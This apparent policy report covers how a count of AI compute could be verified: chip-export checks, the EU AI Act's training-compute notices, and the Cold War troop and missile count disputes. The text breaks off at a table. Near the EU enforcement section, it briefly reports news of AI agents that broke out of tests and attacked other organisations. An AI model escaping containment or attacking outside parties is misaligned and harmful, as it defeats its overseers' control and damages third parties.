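*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten ways that governments or companies could start checking on exported chips within about a year. The methods are meant to enforce US export controls, but the paper suggests that they could also help monitor an international agreement.

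The least intrusive method is to check documents. An auditor picks chips at random and follows each one through contracts, shipping papers and the data centre's intake records. This can reveal direct sales to banned buyers. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low, because sellers can forge papers and the trail is hard to follow once a foreign reseller owns the chips.

Discrepancies between two countries' customs data can reveal smuggling on a larger scale. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. But the comparison can't identify the chips or their buyers, and it would miss smuggling if the goods were mislabeled at both ends.

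Visiting a site and reading serial numbers provides much stronger evidence. If 5% of the chips on a site's list are gone, a random sample of 60 from the list has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. However, sampling only helps if the chips at the site are real. In the Supermicro case, Avellar and Grunewald report, prosecutors allege that smugglers set up non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers they had already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore also test whether the machines run. Another option is to demand at short notice that the customer send back a particular chip, which a customer who has sold it can't do. Video tours cost less than visits, but operators can stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

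Location checks could run continuously. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since networks are often slow. The chip must also prove its identity, or another machine could reply in its place. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, though it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. It also can't show who is renting the chip.

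Checking serial numbers or locations requires a list of chips, and US export filings are a poor one because they record cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now. Analysts can use satellite images to find sites without a list, though they easily miss small ones. They can then estimate a site's capacity, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, putting its computing power at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat totals of known Chinese clusters as lower bounds because China publishes so little about them.

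Electricity use shows how much equipment a site could be running, but not which chips it uses. Huawei's large systems do less computing per unit of power than comparable American ones, according to Chan, so the same electricity use means fewer H100-equivalents if the chips are Huawei's. Power data would be most useful alongside import records. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose both, The Vanguard USA reports.

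The most direct check on rented computing is an audit of how much capacity a cloud company has provided to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as moderately effective and note that nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

The export records don't cover chips made in China, which make up about a third of Zakaria's total. To count them, inspectors would need the factories' own accounts of wafers, yields and memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar method, which compares chip output with the processors, packaging and memory that go into the chips. A factory that understated its output would also have to hide the memory it bought.

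### The ratio of US to Chinese computing

Published ratios of US to Chinese computing power range from about 7 to 1 to more than 100 to 1, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. AI Frontiers puts the current ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The highest ratios compare only new production. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. The estimate varies depending on whether 4-bit or 8-bit speeds are used for Nvidia's newer chips. With unrestricted H200 exports, the ratio would fall to between 1.2 to 1 and 6.7 to 1.

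Testimony published by the Hudson Institute cites another of the think tank's estimates, in which the ratio of US production to Huawei's alone is between 43 to 1 and 111 to 1.

A negotiator could quote whichever ratio suited their argument. The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, chips sold in the last 12 months make up about 60% of the computing power ever sold, so a starting count needs an exact date.

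### The view from Beijing

Chinese analysts estimating the American stock would have better commercial data. Epoch AI attributes 71% of the world's AI computing power to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which publish accounts. But the American stock is so large that small percentage errors matter. If the United States has 72% of about 20 million H100-equivalents, a 5% error is 720,000, slightly more than Zakaria's estimate of all the Ascend 910B and 910C chips Huawei has supplied to China.

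If a Chinese company rents an American company's cluster in Malaysia, Beijing could argue that the chips are American, while Washington could argue that they add to China's capacity. Each government would want the chips counted as the other's if the agreement set ceilings, and as its own if the agreement let each side keep what it had declared.

Military and intelligence computing would be harder to estimate. The figures for computing clusters on *US vs China*, a website that compares the two countries' AI industries, exclude classified government systems. Beijing could try to find an upper limit by subtracting every chip with a known commercial owner from the number sold, but Epoch AI's ownership data leave about 4.5 million chips without a named owner. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial use, though Beijing could not prove that from public records.

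Washington could declare a total for its classified computers without saying where they are, but Beijing would have to take that total on trust. The two governments could instead leave military computing out of both counts, though either could later remove chips from its count by calling them military.

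## The European Union's duty to notify training compute

Governments can force companies to declare things in a way they can't force one another. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they train a model with more than a set amount of compute. The duty covers any company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. The Commission's AI Office handles the notices and investigates developers that may have broken the rules.

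### From the threshold to the notice

The Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These developers must evaluate their models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets the test. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below this threshold.

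The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text of the law as of July 2026, requires developers to give notice within two weeks after their model crosses the threshold or they learn that it will. They usually learn this before the model crosses it, because they reserve their chips long before they use them. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask developers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists, since any further training by the developer counts towards the same model. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

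The notice should contain the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a description of how the developer arrived at it, including any approximations. The guidelines don't require chip-hours, dates or logs at this stage, so a notice can contain less checkable detail than DeepSeek's voluntary report gave outsiders.

A developer can contest the classification when it notifies, but its argument has to concern the model's capabilities rather than its training compute. It must show, for example with benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts them, it can still reverse the decision if it later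 learns that the developer's information was incomplete or misleading.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk without a notice from the developer. If the developer crossed the threshold and failed to notify, the Commission can fine it, and the duties apply from the moment of crossing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, based on criteria that include size, benchmark results and number of business users. In that case the duties start only when the developer learns of the decision, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

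The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish their compute figures.

### Which computation counts

As a general rule, developers must count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then give examples.

| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's weights, in pre-training or later | Yes |
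| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Earlier training of other weights that the developer built into the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the stronger model that a distilled model imitates | No |
| Training separate models that score answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
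| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

These rules would have settled much of the argument over DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek would have left its eight reported trial runs and the training of R1 out of its compute total. It would have included the compute used to generate private training examples for V3 with R1, including the examples that DeepSeek discarded.

The exclusions also mean that a very capable model, especially a distilled one, can have a modest training-compute figure. The Commission would then have to rely on its power to designate the model.

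Developers can estimate training compute either from the hardware or from the model's architecture, but the two methods can give different answers for the same run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again, which can add two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. The chips then do up to a third more work than the architecture formula predicts, and a developer using the hardware method has to subtract the extra operations. All operations count equally whatever the number format, so a developer can't lower its figure by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

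The guidelines also appear to misstate when developers can use the shortcut of six operations per parameter per token. They allow it for dense models whose parameter count is much larger than a twelfth of the input length in tokens, a condition that practically every modern language model meets. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites for the formula, instead compares the input length with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the parameter count. A developer training on very long texts could therefore follow the guidelines and still undercount its compute.

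The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true figure may be on the other side of the threshold. Under the guidelines, the duty to notify depends on the estimate, not on the top of its range.

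The Commission can tolerate such a wide margin because it mostly needs to know whether a model is above or below a single threshold. Denain and Wu's wide range for a $100 million run would be a poor basis for a treaty limit, but all of it is above the EU's threshold.

### When a modified model counts as new

The guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model as the developer of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original has systemic risk, the new model does too, and the company that made the modification must notify the Commission.

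Companies that don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. This limit is normally stricter than one based on the real figure, so companies have a reason to find that figure out.

The one-third rule leaves a gap for models just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold, but neither company clearly has to notify, because the second added less than a third of the original compute and the first did no further training. But the rule is only indicative, and the Commission could depart from it or designate the model.

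### A dispute at the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a dense model on 4,000 H100s for 70 days. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer estimates utilisation at 37.5%, which gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and adds 0.2 × 10²⁴ for generating the private synthetic text used in training. The total of 9.2 × 10²⁴ is below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the developer documents its method and sends no notice.

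The AI Office learns the number of chips and the length of the run from an interview with one of the engineers. It assumes 50% utilisation, the figure used in the worked examples in the Commission's guidelines, and estimates that the run used 1.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

The Office can first raise the matter informally and then request the developer's records. Even below the threshold, developers normally have to keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources they used for training. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk, which is the point in dispute here. If this model is open-source, the Office can still ask questions, but the developer may not have this documentation ready.

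Suppose the developer does have logs, and they show that the chips ran at 50%, but that a quarter of their work was repeated calculation to save memory. The repeated work doesn't count, so the developer's 37.5% was right. The records also show that the developer used a 100-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, kept only a tenth of it, and counted only that tenth. Counting all of it adds 2.0 × 10²⁴ instead of 0.2 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵.

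The developer could reply that its figure was within 30% of the correct one, which is all the guidelines require. The Commission could answer that the margin is for imprecise measurement, not for leaving out computation that the guidelines expressly include. The guidelines don't resolve this, so a court might have to decide.

The Commission could designate the model if the developer failed to notify it. It could also fine the developer, but only if the breach was intentional or negligent, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Negligence would probably be harder to prove against a developer that had written down its assumptions at the time.

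The developer's best option may be to notify late and argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold and compares it with the leading models at the time of notification. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has a better chance of an exemption than one trained with 10²⁶, and its chances improve as other models get better. If the Commission thinks the model is unusually capable, it can designate the model on that ground without settling the compute figure. Testing the model would help with that decision but would not show how much computation went into training it.

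### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers that on 2 August 2025 had trained, were training or were planning to train a model above the threshold were supposed to notify the Commission within two weeks if they intended to release it later. This was in effect a small initial declaration. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. If information about their old training data is missing or too burdensome to retrieve, they can disclose and justify the gap. A treaty could use a similar rule for lost compute records.

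Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, gain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office prefers to start with technical talks with developers and can use formal powers when talks are not enough.

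The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq. One set of requests concerned the safety of advanced models, and the other copyright and training data. Accounts also differ on how many companies received them. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives a total of more than 30, while Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests alone. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, put the numbers at about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. None of these accounts mentions questions about compute figures, though Mätzler writes that the Office expected developers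 to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk.

The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against the two American companies, possibly that month, over a series of incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations.

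Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models that are still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed in part, but said that the Act would apply once a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. This question also affects compute notices, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. A developer could train a very large model for its own research and argue that it need not give notice. The guidelines narrow this exception by treating a model as on the market if the developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service. A treaty meant to limit AI development would also need to cover research models.

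No public dispute over a notified compute figure had emerged by early December 2026. The Commission must keep developers' confidential information secret, so outsiders may have no figure to dispute. The AI Office also has limited capacity to check the figures. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

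Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed other duties but left those for general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explain. The amendments also let the AI Office inspect companies' premises, but only when investigating certain AI systems, such as those a developer builds on its own model. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. Developers therefore still depend on the 2025 guidelines to count compute.

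Draft rules from October 2026 would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, to a maximum of ten. If the rules pass in this form, a developer whose compute figure is near the threshold would be wise to keep its training logs for ten years.

### Compute thresholds in US law

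The United States briefly had a broader federal reporting duty. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, companies had to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, along with their security measures and test results. They also had to report the location and total power of any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. This was closer to a treaty declaration than the EU's rule because it covered hardware as well as training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised a rule for regular reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's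 RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with a similar threshold. Both states use compute mainly to decide which developers the law covers, and focus on safety plans and incident reports, so a developer that underestimates its compute may never come to their attention.

### What a regulator has that a treaty partner lacks

The Commission has jurisdiction over companies that want to sell in the EU. A foreign developer must appoint a representative there before it releases a model, and the Commission can restrict the model or order its withdrawal. The Commission's decisions take effect without the developer's consent, although the developer can challenge them in court. A government has no comparable authority over another government whose declaration it doubts, and the two may not accept any court's ruling.

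The Commission can demand documents, which lets it check a figure against records that outsiders never see. In the example above, it needed the logs to discover both the repeated calculations and the discarded text. A developer that refuses to answer or gives misleading information risks a fine for that alone, even if its model is below the threshold. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Treaty partners can agree to give each other access to records, but if one later refuses, the other can only bargain, retaliate or leave.

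Governments could use laws like the AI Act to collect figures from their own companies and then declare the totals to one another. The other party would still have to trust the government that collected them, and might never see the underlying logs, because they contain trade secrets that the regulator has to protect.

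## The Vienna troop talks of 1973 to 1989, which never agreed a count

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over how many soldiers each could keep in Central Europe, in talks known as Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). From 1976 they disagreed about how many soldiers the Pact already had there, and the talks ended without a treaty.

### Equal ceilings and unequal cuts

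The talks covered West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg on one side, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. NATO wanted each alliance to reduce its forces in this area to about 700,000 ground troops, or 900,000 including air forces. Each alliance's cut would be its starting count minus this ceiling, so every extra soldier in the starting count meant one more to withdraw or disband.

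NATO presented its estimates in November 1973, putting the Pact at 925,000 ground troops and itself at 777,000 (Brady, 1981, *Negotiating European Security*). The Pact gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 air force personnel as of 1 January that year. NATO's estimates of Pact forces for the same date were more than 150,000 higher for ground troops and 17,700 higher for air forces.

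| Ground troops, January 1976 | Using the Pact's figure | Using NATO's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pact troops in the area | 805,000 | about 960,000 |
| Pact cut needed to reach 700,000 | 105,000 | about 260,000 |
| NATO cut needed to reach 700,000 | 91,000 | 91,000 |

The two alliances were already almost equal by the Pact's count and would make similar cuts, but by NATO's count the Pact had to remove almost three soldiers for every one that NATO removed.

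The Pact had first proposed that both sides cut their forces by the same percentage, about 17%. By NATO's count, that would have left the Pact with roughly 800,000 ground troops and NATO with 660,000. In June 1978, the Pact accepted the equal ceiling of 700,000, on condition that NATO accept the Pact's figures. This was a smaller concession than it looked, because by those figures the ceiling required the Pact to remove 105,000 ground troops, fewer than the about 137,000 it would have removed under its own 17% proposal.

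NATO could not simply accept the condition. If its estimate was right, the Pact would have had about 855,000 troops left after its cuts, and NATO would have considered the Pact in breach of the treaty from the first day.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Brady suggests the two sides may have been counting different people. NATO counted everyone in army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did a job that normally belongs to ground forces. A uniformed soldier who built railways or worked on a farm would count under NATO's rule but perhaps not under the Pact's. When both sides broke down their totals in March 1978, the gap was largest for Soviet and Polish troops. Soldiers doing civilian work might explain part of that, but the figures were not detailed enough to show it. NATO asked for the strength of each division and a longer discussion of counting rules. The Pact replied that NATO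 couldn't promise that more detail would close the gap, and accused it of using the dispute to gather intelligence.

Another possibility is that Soviet units had fewer men than NATO assumed. Jonathan Dean, who had led the US delegation until 1981, raised it in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna*. The Pact refused to reveal the peacetime strength of Soviet divisions in East Germany because doing so would show how ready they were to fight. If the divisions were under strength, the Pact's total could have been correct, but the Soviet Union could have proved it only by revealing a military weakness.

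Western intelligence could easily have made an error of this kind. *MBFR Options* (Hill, 1983), a secret paper that US officials prepared for the White House, says the United States had no direct means of counting the Pact's soldiers. Analysts identified units and estimated how many men each one had, using assumptions about Eastern manpower policy that rested on fragmentary evidence. If the real units were on average 16% smaller than the analysts assumed, the whole gap would disappear. The analysts had particularly low confidence in their figures for non-combat units, which made up about a quarter of the Pact's ground forces. On NATO's count, those units had 240,000 people, well above the gap.

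Western estimates also changed. NATO's figure rose from 925,000 for 1973 to about 960,000 for January 1976, while the CIA (1976) used 950,000 in a briefing that August. Some of the increase may have been real. By January 1986, Dean put the gap at about 180,000.

The remaining explanation is that the Pact lied. Its 1976 figure put it within about 14,000 ground troops of NATO, which supported its claim that the two sides were already equal. Bluth, a professor of international studies who used East German military archives, describes the Eastern side as trying to preserve its advantages while constraining West Germany's forces. This gives the Pact a motive for lying but does not show that its figures were false.

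The *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988) records that in July 1988 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his Pact colleagues that any figures they published had to be exact. He said the West knew their forces to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks, and would accuse them of lying if they declared less, while inspections would expose them if they declared more. Yazov credited Western intelligence with far more precision than it claimed. Hill's paper had warned that Western intelligence might not promptly detect violations of up to several tens of thousands of men. Yazov did not admit that the Pact's earlier figures were false, but his argument suggests that its ministers saw honest figures as a choice they had to justify.

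The two sides tested very little of this. In June 1980, they exchanged new figures for January of that year, and the gap was again about 150,000. This made a one-off mistake in the 1976 figures unlikely, but it did not show which of the other explanations was right. No inspector visited a unit to count its men under MBFR.

In January 1989, the Pact published detailed figures for its forces in and around Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* compares them with NATO's. The Pact declared 59,500 tanks, 8,000 more than NATO had estimated, and 65% more artillery. It put NATO's manpower at 3.7 million, while NATO put it at 2.2 million, chiefly because the Pact included navies and air forces. A Western official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* said that the Pact still had to explain how it defined its terms. The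 figures show that a difference in definitions could be many times larger than the gap that had divided the negotiators, but they covered too wide an area to show who had been right about Central Europe in 1976.

### Whether to agree the figures first

NATO insisted on agreed figures before anyone withdrew. It needed them to calculate the cuts, and it wanted a baseline for judging later complaints about compliance.

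In principle, an equal ceiling doesn't require an opening count if inspectors can reliably count what each side has at the end. But counting soldiers would have been just as hard after the cuts as before them. Hill expected inspections to help confirm how Pact units were organised, but not to provide a direct count of their men. Even attempting such a count would have required more access than either side would accept. Hill concluded that any agreement based on manpower would probably leave the West somewhat uncertain about whether the Pact was complying.

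The Pact argued that the forces were already equal and that both sides could therefore cut without agreeing on figures. It called the data dispute a tactic to delay serious negotiation. In November 1980, it proposed a three-year freeze based on the figures already presented. In June 1983, it offered a draft treaty with some on-site inspection, but all except one of its verification measures would have started only after the cuts were complete.

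In December 1979, NATO tried to narrow the dispute by proposing a first step in which the United States would withdraw 13,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 30,000. Because these numbers were fixed, they did not depend on the starting count. Before the withdrawal, the two sides would have needed to agree only on the number of American and Soviet ground troops, but the Soviet figures were among the most disputed.

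By 1983, US officials were considering whether to postpone agreement on figures. One option was to sign a treaty, inspect each other's forces and withdraw troops only if the inspections produced an agreed count. Hill wrote that this might push the Pact to accept NATO's figures, or else to withdraw soldiers before the inspections so that its own figures became true. Such a withdrawal would have given NATO much of what it wanted without requiring the Pact to admit anything. A government that had understated its stock of AI chips could similarly scrap the surplus before inspectors arrived.

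Another option, favoured by West Germany and Britain, was to make the first American and Soviet withdrawals before agreeing on the figures. But if the later inspections failed to settle the count, Washington might find it politically impossible to send the 13,000 American soldiers back.

### The Western offer of December 1985

On 5 December 1985, NATO dropped its demand for prior agreement on a troop count. Sir Geoffrey Howe, the British foreign secretary, set out the terms in Parliament (Hansard, 1985). The United States would withdraw 5,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 11,500. Both alliances would then promise not to increase their forces in the area for three years, while they exchanged figures and checked them.

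The withdrawals were about 2.5% of each country's ground troops in the area, based on NATO's 1973 figures. If the Pact's count later proved false, NATO would have lost little. The Los Angeles Times article *West Proposes Military Pullback for Central Europe* adds that each side would declare its remaining forces down to battalion level and the locations of their barracks. Each could then carry out 30 inspections a year. The agreement would lapse after three years unless the two sides negotiated further cuts.

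Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and Chancellor Helmut Kohl had both written to President Reagan to urge a new initiative, despite misgivings in the Pentagon. The offer also adopted the Pact's February 1985 idea of a limited agreement with small initial withdrawals. According to a White House statement of May 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986), the Pact nevertheless rejected it and returned to verification proposals that were two or three years old. In January 1987, a British minister was still complaining that the Pact had given no realistic response (Hansard, 1987). These accounts come from the Western side, and the Pact may have seen its reply differently.

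The terms help to explain the rejection. NATO no longer required the Pact to agree with its figures, but it now wanted much more detailed ones. The Pact had refused to give the strength of its divisions, and NATO was asking for the strength and location of every battalion, plus access to the barracks. An American official in Vienna admitted that this was "an awful lot for them to swallow". Dean supported the offer but thought the inspections were too many and too long. In return, the Pact would get the withdrawal of 5,000 American soldiers but no cut in the West German army, which it particularly wanted to limit. Brady calculated that the Pact's earlier demand for proportional cuts would have removed about 45,000 West German soldiers.

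### Cause or symptom

Negotiators and observers often blamed the deadlock on the dispute over troop figures. Howe called prior agreement on data the main obstacle, and in February 1988 the Federation of American Scientists still described the talks as deadlocked over troop data and verification. Dean pointed out that the two sides had settled many other questions during the dispute. By the end of 1980, the Pact had accepted the principle of equal ceilings and apparently dropped its demand for separate limits on each country's forces. It also seemed willing to leave weapons for later.

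Neither side came to Vienna mainly to reduce its forces. Brady writes that the Pact joined the talks in exchange for Western participation in the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a separate negotiation that the Soviet Union wanted. The Nixon administration needed an argument against Senator Mike Mansfield's campaign to bring American troops home, and the talks let it say that the United States should not withdraw them for nothing in return while it was negotiating. Nobody involved in the preparations expected large cuts soon.

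Hill's paper shows that these motives persisted ten years later. US officials still valued the talks as a way to resist pressure from Congress for unilateral withdrawals, and they worried that even a partial agreement would increase pressure to cut Western defence budgets. West Germany wanted a new proposal partly to make its arms-control policy look credible while NATO prepared to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe. The talks could serve all these purposes without producing a treaty.

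The 1985 offer is the closest thing to a test of the two explanations, though not a clean one, because NATO replaced its demand for agreed figures with another demand the Pact disliked. If the demand for agreed figures had been the only obstacle, dropping it should have led to a treaty or at least to serious bargaining. Dean expected room to negotiate the number of inspections, but the Los Angeles Times' *Force Reduction Talks Enter 15th Year With Proposal to Start Over* (1987) reports that by January 1987 both alliances were waiting for a new forum to replace the talks.

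Weak political interest probably explains more of the failure than the disputed figures do, but the dispute was also a real obstacle. It concerned about 155,000 soldiers, and settling it would have required the Pact to reveal military secrets and might have forced NATO to admit that its estimates were wrong. For most of the talks, neither alliance wanted a treaty enough to take those risks. By 1988, the Soviet defence minister was arguing for exact figures and expected the West to check them on site. The Vienna talks closed in February 1989. In 1990, members of the same two alliances signed a treaty on conventional forces with exchanged counts and inspections, though it limited weapons, which are easier to count than soldiers.

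## The INF and CFE treaties, which exchanged counts and then inspected them

In December 1987, while the Vienna talks were still deadlocked, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which they exchanged missile counts and then checked them on site. The treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American intelligence agencies could not agree on whether the Soviet count was complete, but the treaty took effect anyway. In 1990, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) applied the same method to tanks, artillery and aircraft. The main dispute over the CFE counts was about which weapons the treaty covered.

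### The INF data memorandum

The INF parties declared their counts in a memorandum attached to the treaty, with figures as of 1 November 1987. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces it as *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*. The memorandum gives the location of each base, depot, factory and test range, and the number of missiles, launchers and support vehicles there. It also gives the size and weight of each type, so that inspectors could identify a missile by measuring and weighing it.

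The most disputed figure was for the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory. The memorandum implies a total of 650, because it lists 650 second stages for Soviet intermediate-range missiles and only the SS-20 had a second stage. Of these missiles, 405 were at operating bases. Most of the other 245 were in storage, including 144 at one depot at Kolosovo, in Belarus, but 36 were still under construction at a factory in Votkinsk, near the Urals.

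A Congressional Quarterly summary in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a file of speeches and press cuttings, gives the original totals as 1,836 Soviet missiles at 128 declared sites and 859 American missiles at 30. Both governments updated their figures when the treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet total had risen to 1,846 missiles at 130 sites, and the American total had fallen to 846 at 31. The changes were small, but inspectors using the previous November's list would have found discrepancies that had nothing to do with cheating.

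### Sixty days to visit every site

The baseline inspections had to take place between 30 and 90 days after the INF treaty entered into force. American teams therefore had 60 days to check 130 Soviet sites, while Soviet teams checked the 31 American ones. The first American inspection was on 1 July 1988 at Rechitsa, an SS-20 base in Belarus, according to the International Information Programs account. To move the teams, the Air Force flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow and 31 from Japan to Ulan-Ude in Siberia, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

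According to a Soviet general quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, an inspection team had up to 24 hours after landing to name the site it wanted to see. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there, and the inspection could last another 24. The Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit* reports that the inspectors carried tape measures, torches, scales and cameras.

At a listed site, inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a listed item. The size limit was one of the last things the negotiators settled. On 6 December 1987, two days before the signing, the Americans were still insisting on access to structures too small for a whole SS-20 but big enough for one of its stages, according to a New York Times article in the CIA file. The Soviet side gave in that night. An SS-20 was 16.5 metres long and its first stage only 8.6 metres,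 so a limit based on the whole missile would have let the Soviet Union hide dismantled missiles in ordinary sheds.

By the end of August, the Americans had finished their 114 baseline inspections and 16 close-out inspections, which checked that declared sites no longer had any missiles. The director of the American inspection agency put the number of sites at 133 in a talk published by the National Academies Press, while the agency's official history gives 130. The difference may be three missile assembly plants that the Soviet Union had declared but that the treaty exempted from baseline inspections.

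The later destruction of the missiles provided another check. Inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy each one, including the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991, according to Harahan (2019), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. That total is four more than the Soviet Union had declared for November 1987, but the update and the unfinished missiles at Votkinsk could easily explain the difference. The Soviet list was therefore correct, or very nearly. But inspectors could visit only listed sites, so they could not have found an SS-20 in an unlisted warehouse.

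### Four American estimates and one Soviet number

The United States could count SS-20 launchers by satellite. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet SS-20 Force Not Cut, U.S. Asserts* reports that in October 1985 a State Department official said the United States saw 441. Spare missiles were much harder to count because they were in canisters under roofs. Reason's *Trust But Verify* explains that analysts counted sheds and assumed they contained missiles. Some agencies assumed that the Soviet Union had one missile per launcher, and others as many as five. For the 405 launchers at operating bases, those assumptions would give totals from 405 to more than 2,000 missiles.

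The agencies' estimates were classified, but the New York City Tribune published several of them in February 1988, citing unnamed sources. The article is in the CIA file.

| Source | SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|
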